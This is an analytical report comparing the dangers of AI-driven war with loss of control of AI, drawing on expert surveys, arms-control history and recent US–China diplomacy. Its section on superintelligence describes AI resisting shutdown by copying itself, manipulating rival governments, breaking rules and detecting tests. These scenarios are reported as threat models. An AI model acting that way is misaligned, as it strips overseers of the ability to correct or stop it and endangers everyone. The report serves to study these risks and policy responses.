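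The most useful focus for further work also changes. At first, halving the risk of loss of control removes 5 percentage points of danger, while halving the risk of war removes 2.5. After the technical work succeeds, halving the remaining risk of loss of control removes only 1 point.

But these numbers give equal weight to every catastrophe. Suppose that loss of control would kill all 8 billion people and the war would kill 800 million. A 2 per cent chance of loss of control then means an average of 160 million deaths, compared with 40 million for a 5 per cent chance of war. By this measure, war is the graver danger only if the chance of loss of control is below 0.5 per cent. The threshold would be lower still for people who also care about the future generations that extinction would prevent.

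Success at alignment might also make governments more willing to use AI in war. In the example, technical work removed 8 points of risk, so the chance of war would have to rise from 5 to 13 per cent to cancel out that gain. Alignment is therefore very valuable even if it doesn't make war less likely.

Expert estimates don't show such a clear reversal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies did nothing new, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent, and from AI misalignment at about 17 per cent. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts, the estimates fell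 to 12 and 9 per cent.

Both dangers fell by a little under half, so their order didn't change. The experts seem to have expected progress on both at once, whereas in the invented example technical work succeeds and diplomacy makes no progress.

The category of weapons and cyberattacks also differs from war. It would include a cyberattack that killed nobody if it cost enough, but might exclude a war that started because one side feared the other's AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are specialists in AI risk rather than tested forecasters, and that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events.

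### The case that superintelligence would defeat every side

Rendall and colleagues argue that any account of AI and international relations is badly incomplete if it ignores loss of control. A superintelligence with its own aims might end the contest between nations by taking charge. It could harm people without hating them, by using resources they need, much as a dam builder floods an anthill.

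They also reject the idea that people could just switch a superintelligence off. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it on.

Divisions between societies would make this easier. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. If societies were already at war, it might be quite easy for the AI to play them off against each other.

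Some evidence supports the underlying worry. Some AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, and leading models can often detect when somebody is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

If loss of control could kill everyone, it could be a graver danger than war even if it were much less likely, because even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors. This is the strongest reason for putting loss of control first. Of the developments discussed here, only success at making AI obedient would clearly weaken this reason.

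However, wars have happened throughout history, while nobody has seen an AI take control of a country. Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Amadori and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk of human extinction from superintelligence at 50 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 10 to 25 per cent, which includes the risk from deliberate misuse. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 evidence review that Rendall and colleagues cite, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

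In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will depend on how fast people, organisations and institutions change, and that they usually change much more slowly than the technology improves. If they are right, people will probably have more time to notice and correct dangerous systems. Conflict would then be a larger share of the danger, since hostile institutions can do a great deal of harm with AI that is far from superintelligent. But slower change would also make sudden shifts in power less likely, which weakens one of the main reasons for a preventive war.

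### Conflict as a cause of loss of control

Conflict might matter mainly because it makes people careless with AI. Rivals in a race have a reason to skimp on safety work, and their secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. Rendall and colleagues add that rivals will find it harder to cooperate on safety research, even though both would lose if either side's AI escaped control.

Fear of a rival can also change which risks leaders accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. A government that sees its rival as a threat to its way of life would be particularly tempted, so cultural hostility could make loss of control more likely even if it never led to war.

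More competitors make the problem worse, because the least careful one may decide the outcome. Suppose ten projects each have a system too dangerous to release, and each project has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

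The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Their estimate fell to 7 per cent if practical efforts were made to reduce the risk, a larger proportional fall than for misalignment or weapons. That seems optimistic, given how hard it is for rival states to trust each other.

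Smaller wars could also lead to loss of control. Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways this might happen:

- An army under pressure may use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly.
- A state that has lost officials and soldiers may let AI do their work, which gives a misaligned system more information, more authority and less supervision.
- In a war zone, outsiders may not see that an AI system is misbehaving, may blame the enemy for what it does, or may be unable to reach the computers and shut them down.

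Each of the three routes has a plausible objection. Soldiers want weapons that work reliably, so war could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable AI. Governments could use AI to help officials rather than replace them, and cheap satellite images might make a war zone easier to watch. All three routes also require weaker states or armed groups to have AI capable enough to escape control. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work, and they don't try to estimate the risk.

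If these arguments are right, asking whether conflict or technical failure is worse can be misleading, because part of the danger comes from both. The earlier example had a 10 per cent chance of loss of control and a 5 per cent chance of war. If the chance of loss of control would be only 4 per cent without a race, ending the rivalry would remove 11 percentage points of danger, 6 from loss of control and 5 from war. Technical work that cut loss of control to 2 per cent would remove 8 points.

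But nobody knows how to end rivalry between great powers. If diplomacy could only halve the rivalry's effects, it would remove 5.5 points, and the technical work would still do more good.

### Several crises at once

The comparison may also be too simple because it treats each danger separately. Bales's "polycrisis" is a set of AI harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. It could include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth, none of which has to be catastrophic by itself.

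Bales expects these harms to interact mainly because some of them make a society worse at dealing with the rest. High unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust it, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people may be able to protect themselves and so have little reason to help. Disinformation can leave the public unable to agree about what has gone wrong.

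Hostility between groups could easily become part of such a crisis. Terrorist attacks might make communities suspicious of each other while the police were busy restoring the power supply. If Posen is right about how groups behave when the state can't protect them, a single fake video could then start a war.

Bales thinks a polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power or in people handing most decisions to AI. A polycrisis could also make an AI takeover more likely, because a system would need less skill to seize power if a few people had already put it in charge of a great deal, and a divided society would be slower to recognise the danger and respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* likewise describes AI as changing how global risks spread and interact.

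Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. Harms can also limit each other. A dramatic accident, for example, might persuade governments to regulate AI before something worse happens. The argument is very hard to test, because almost any bad event could count as part of a polycrisis. But the argument is still a good reason to distrust any ranking that adds up separate risks, including the numerical examples above.

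### What experts have thought

The most direct comparison of expert opinion comes from an old survey, answered in August 2020 by 75 researchers working on AI safety and governance. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various explanations were. One explanation was a war between people that would not have been catastrophic without AI. Another was deliberate misuse outside such a war, and three involved AI systems gaining influence or pursuing the wrong goals.

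The median answer for each of these five explanations was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so war looked about as likely as any of the others. But the median researcher gave the three versions of technical failure 50 per cent in total, which made war look much less likely than technical failure as a whole. The dangers seemed about equal largely because the survey divided technical failure into three.

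The researchers also disagreed widely. For each explanation, at least one of them put the likelihood at 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20 per cent, higher than any named explanation, and Martin later used the respondents' descriptions of these scenarios to develop the categories of societal decay and permanent tyranny. The survey took place more than two years before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence of what experts think now.

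A more recent survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in mid-2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The published results don't separate wars from loss of control. Forecasters also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI, since some expected it to play a part in almost everything.

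When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose three main concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Concentration of power came next, with 23.5 per cent. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

Even people who work on existential risk have become more worried about what humans might do with AI. In February 2026, 43 of 59 leaders and researchers in the field wanted their community to put more effort into preventing a group of people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned very slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. But a seizure of power is different from a war between societies, and critics objected that the organisers had invited mostly like-minded people. The respondents were also judging where extra effort would help, so they may have favoured a neglected danger over a larger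 one that many people already study.

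## What could lower the risk?

Some measures against AI-assisted conflict aim to stop a mistake from turning into a war. Others would slow the AI race, make hatred harder to spread or keep surveillance tools away from abusive governments. By December 2026 governments had made several promises and set up some ways to talk, but they had agreed to almost nothing that a rival could check.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

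A promise that a person will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons should rule out machines like the Soviet Perimeter system, which could start a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor. Britain, France and the United States made this promise in 2022, and China accepted the same principle in Biden and Xi's 2024 statement.

No outsider can inspect the software that controls a rival's nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep humans in control of them rests on trust. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its semi-automatic nuclear launch system, secret, so a government could probably break its word without anyone noticing. The United States and China will probably still keep the promise, because their leaders have little wish to give up control.

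The promise also covers only the final decision. If AI wrongly reported incoming missiles, a person would still decide how to respond, but with false information and only a few minutes to act. Requiring two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to both detect an attack would guard against this better. American early-warning officers already look for this kind of confirmation.

In November 2026 the United States and China seemed to extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any military decision made with AI, which is a much broader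 promise.

The narrower version would require very little. The war with Iran would have met the standard, because the United States chose to attack and officers used Maven to order strikes. An agreement about major operations might also not cover a single drone that fires on the wrong ship. To prevent a "flash war" between automated forces, governments would have to give officers enough time and information to reject a machine's recommendations.

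### UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce the pressure armies feel to remove people from decisions when they expect their rivals to do the same. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Members instead told a group of government experts to draft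 an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, said it regretted the outcome. Both reactions are reasonable. Governments will now write a text, but the countries that blocked a treaty can also block whatever the experts produce.

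The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or are open to one. These states could write their own treaty without the military powers, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel land mines did in 1997. Many countries destroyed their mines because of that ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem, since the countries most afraid of their neighbours would have the most reason to stay out or leave.

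### Checking what a chatbot found

A last-minute check of the intelligence report stopped American troops from boarding the Chinese ship. Military rules could make such checks routine by requiring analysts to label any conclusion that came from a chatbot, attach the original intercepts, and get a second opinion from someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer.

A second opinion is useful only if it is independent. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 1,000 reports. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten would miss only 2, but one who relies on the same outdated records as the chatbot might catch none, which seems to be roughly what went wrong in Minab.

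Since 2007, American intelligence agencies have required analysts to describe how reliable their sources are. This requirement should already discourage analysts from presenting a chatbot's guess as a finding, but it evidently didn't prevent the report about the ship. The main response to Minab has been Central Command's wider use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the software uses newer images and separate records. Otherwise, it may repeat the mistake and make officers more confident in it.

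Checks also take time, and commanders accept delay more easily in peacetime than when a target is about to escape. A sensible rule might therefore require fuller checks for actions with more serious consequences. An officer could send a drone to take another look at a ship after a quick check, but wait for a full one before sending armed troops aboard.

### Talks between the United States and China

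When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference in names is minor, but an agreement on what counts as an AI incident will need more careful wording.

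The channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American power station without anyone in China intending it. American officials might take this for the start of an attack. Beijing could quickly tell them it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. As in Fearon's model, the message would be believable only if it came with something a guilty government would not offer, such as the agent's records or an immediate shutdown that Americans could observe.

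As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). This matters because China has sometimes not answered American calls. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for hours. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

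Hotlines have a better record between Washington and Moscow, which set one up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the two governments used it to explain their fleets' movements in the Mediterranean. If Kempkey and colleagues' formula is roughly right, even modestly better crisis communication could noticeably lower the risk of great-power war.

The talks have done much less about the race itself. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The United States also tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Better communication could prevent a war started by a misunderstanding, but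 it won't reassure a government that correctly believes its rival is trying to stay ahead.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Williams lists unofficial meetings between researchers and former officials from both countries among the responses to the AI race. These meetings can continue even when governments stop talking. Similar meetings between scientists helped prepare Cold War arms control, though it is hard to tell how much they mattered.

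### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
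- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's main concern is loss of control, particularly AI that improves itself without human direction. None of the four aims limits how armed forces use AI, so two hostile governments could meet all of them while preparing for war with each other. The compact could still make conflict less likely by easing the race. If every leading company had to let outsiders check its safety work, a government would have less reason to fear that caution would make it fall behind. The checks would also give officials practice at verification, which any later limit on military AI would need.

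The compact was still a proposal at the start of December. Britain's AI Security Institute had promised to publish draft standards before the Miami summit. The government put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, although some members of Parliament wanted stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Even with that support, G20 declarations are not legally binding, so members would have to write the compact into their own laws or a treaty to make it binding.

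### Making propaganda harder to spread

Platforms can look for coordinated accounts, although AI has made this harder. AI companies can stop propagandists from using their models, and local journalists can give people more reliable information.

Investigators can no longer spot fake accounts that use AI by looking for repeated text, but they have other clues. An operator still needs phone numbers, internet connections and money, and the accounts still have to push the same story at about the same time. However, investigators now have less data, because Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading, in 2024.

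The timing of content moderation matters as much as its accuracy. In August 2018, Facebook removed the account of Myanmar's army chief and dozens of pages linked to the army, a year after the army began driving out the Rohingya.

AI companies can see evidence of propaganda campaigns that social media platforms can't, because propagandists type their plans into the model. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five influence operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained much of an audience through its services. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts, including deciding when each should comment, share or like a post. Such reports help other companies recognise the same operators. However, they don't cover models that people download and run themselves, and each company decides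 what to publish about its own product.

Supporting local-language media is a way to influence belief and behaviour, and there is some good evidence for it. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck had Rwandan communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation programme did little to change people's personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought was normal, including whether people should voice disagreement. That could help where neighbours pressure each other to join in violence.

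*The Reach of Radio* (2020), by Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes, studied radio messages urging fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to go home. It found that the messages led to more defections and fewer deaths. People who knew the local language and the conflict made the programmes. AI could translate and adapt such material cheaply, but funding is a more immediate problem. In 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, including support for independent media in many countries.

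Williams also suggests "digital ceasefires", in which the parties to a conflict agree to limit what they do online. The 2022 agreement that ended Ethiopia's civil war committed both sides to stop hostile propaganda and hate speech, but the government's "media army" shows that such a commitment achieves little if nobody monitors or enforces it.

The main objection to these measures is that governments use them to silence critics. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread what it called false information about its armed forces. It used the law against people who described the killing of Ukrainian civilians. Governments can also cut off the internet on the grounds that this will keep people calm. Ethiopia cut most of Tigray's communications during the war, which made it harder for victims to report massacres and for anyone to disprove false rumours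 of them.

The danger of censorship is greatest where officials judge whether a claim is true. It is safer for a platform to remove accounts because one operator secretly runs hundreds of them. The platform can apply that rule to every side without deciding who is right about a border or a massacre. Outsiders still need to check how the platform applies the rule, because it may be reluctant to remove a network run by a government that could ban it.

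### Limiting surveillance

Export limits are meant to stop governments from buying technology to surveil minorities. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime, on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to them. The blacklist made some components harder to get, but the companies could still sell cameras and software to other governments.

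Export limits by one or two countries leave many other sellers. China and the United States together were the suppliers in only about 28 per cent of the international surveillance deals that Beraja and colleagues counted. Much of the equipment also has ordinary uses. A city can buy cameras to manage traffic and later search the footage for protesters.

An AI company can set limits in its contracts, because a government that uses a leading model usually depends on the company for access and updates. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human supervision, but it did not rule out such weapons permanently. The company sued after the Pentagon labeled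 it a supply chain risk.

Even if Anthropic's limits had held, they would have done little to protect other societies. The limit on surveillance applied to Americans, so it would not have helped a minority abroad. The limit on weapons did not prevent Claude from helping officers rank targets in Iran, because people still ordered the strikes.

Competition also weakens such limits. Soon after the dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar protections. Before the dispute, in February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A government can also use a model that anyone can download, and no company can cut off its access.

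The Pentagon had a fair point that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But laws often lag behind technology, and in the meantime a company's refusal can at least force a public argument. Chinese companies can hardly refuse their government, so contract limits mostly restrain governments that courts and voters already partly restrain.

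### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Arms control works best when each side can see what the other has. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A state can copy a model in minutes, and a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one without changing anything an inspector could see.

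The objection that restraint favours whoever cheats is stronger when cheating brings a larger gain. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 70 units if nobody notices and loses 30 if somebody does. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 70 per cent. If the gain is only 10, a chance above 25 per cent is enough to deter it. An agreement on nuclear launch can therefore survive with poor monitoring, because cheating on it would bring little gain. An agreement not to build superintelligence would need very good monitoring if leaders believed that the first to build it would dominate everyone else.

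Most proposals for verification focus on chips, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. A register could record who owns each chip. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes out and the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. These checks could reveal smuggling, but they wouldn't show what the chip is doing.

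Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how companies use their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, ask the developer to explain how it had trained the model, and rerun small parts of the training to check the explanation. If a forbidden project used 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the project's chips 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

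Inspections work only for chips the inspectors know about. A secret site with 100,000 advanced chips would be hard to hide, because it might use 140 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Many small sites would be much harder to find. The threshold would also have to keep falling, because training a language model to a given standard has required less and less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a project three years later could train an equally capable model with about 4 per cent of the original computing power, and so stay under a fixed limit.

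Monitoring can also make a country less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections good enough to catch cheating may reveal enough to help a rival attack. American spies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraqi military and security sites. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to worry about Americans inspecting their data centres, especially while Americans discuss sabotaging them.

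Engineers could reduce this problem with equipment that reports only whether a data centre has broken a rule. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and either might suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. It therefore makes sense to develop and test the equipment before governments need it, because a crisis would leave no time to do so.

### Have similar agreements held?

The treaty banning chemical weapons has the best record among agreements that inspectors can check. It came into force in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. But Syria kept some of its weapons after joining in 2013 and used sarin against its own people in 2017, and Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

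Agreements on nuclear weapons have partly held. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for countries with little interest in them being more likely to join. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also helped. But North Korea joined the treaty, broke its rules, and left in 2003.

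Limits on the nuclear arsenals of the great powers have been more fragile. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. For decades these agreements limited forces and made them easier to monitor, but they broke down as the relations that had made them possible worsened.

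The treaty banning biological weapons is the most worrying precedent for a ban on dangerous AI. It came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. An AI ban would have much the same weakness, since a data centre training a medical model looks like one training a military model. But large AI projects need far more chips and electricity than a biological laboratory does, so inspectors could start by looking for those.
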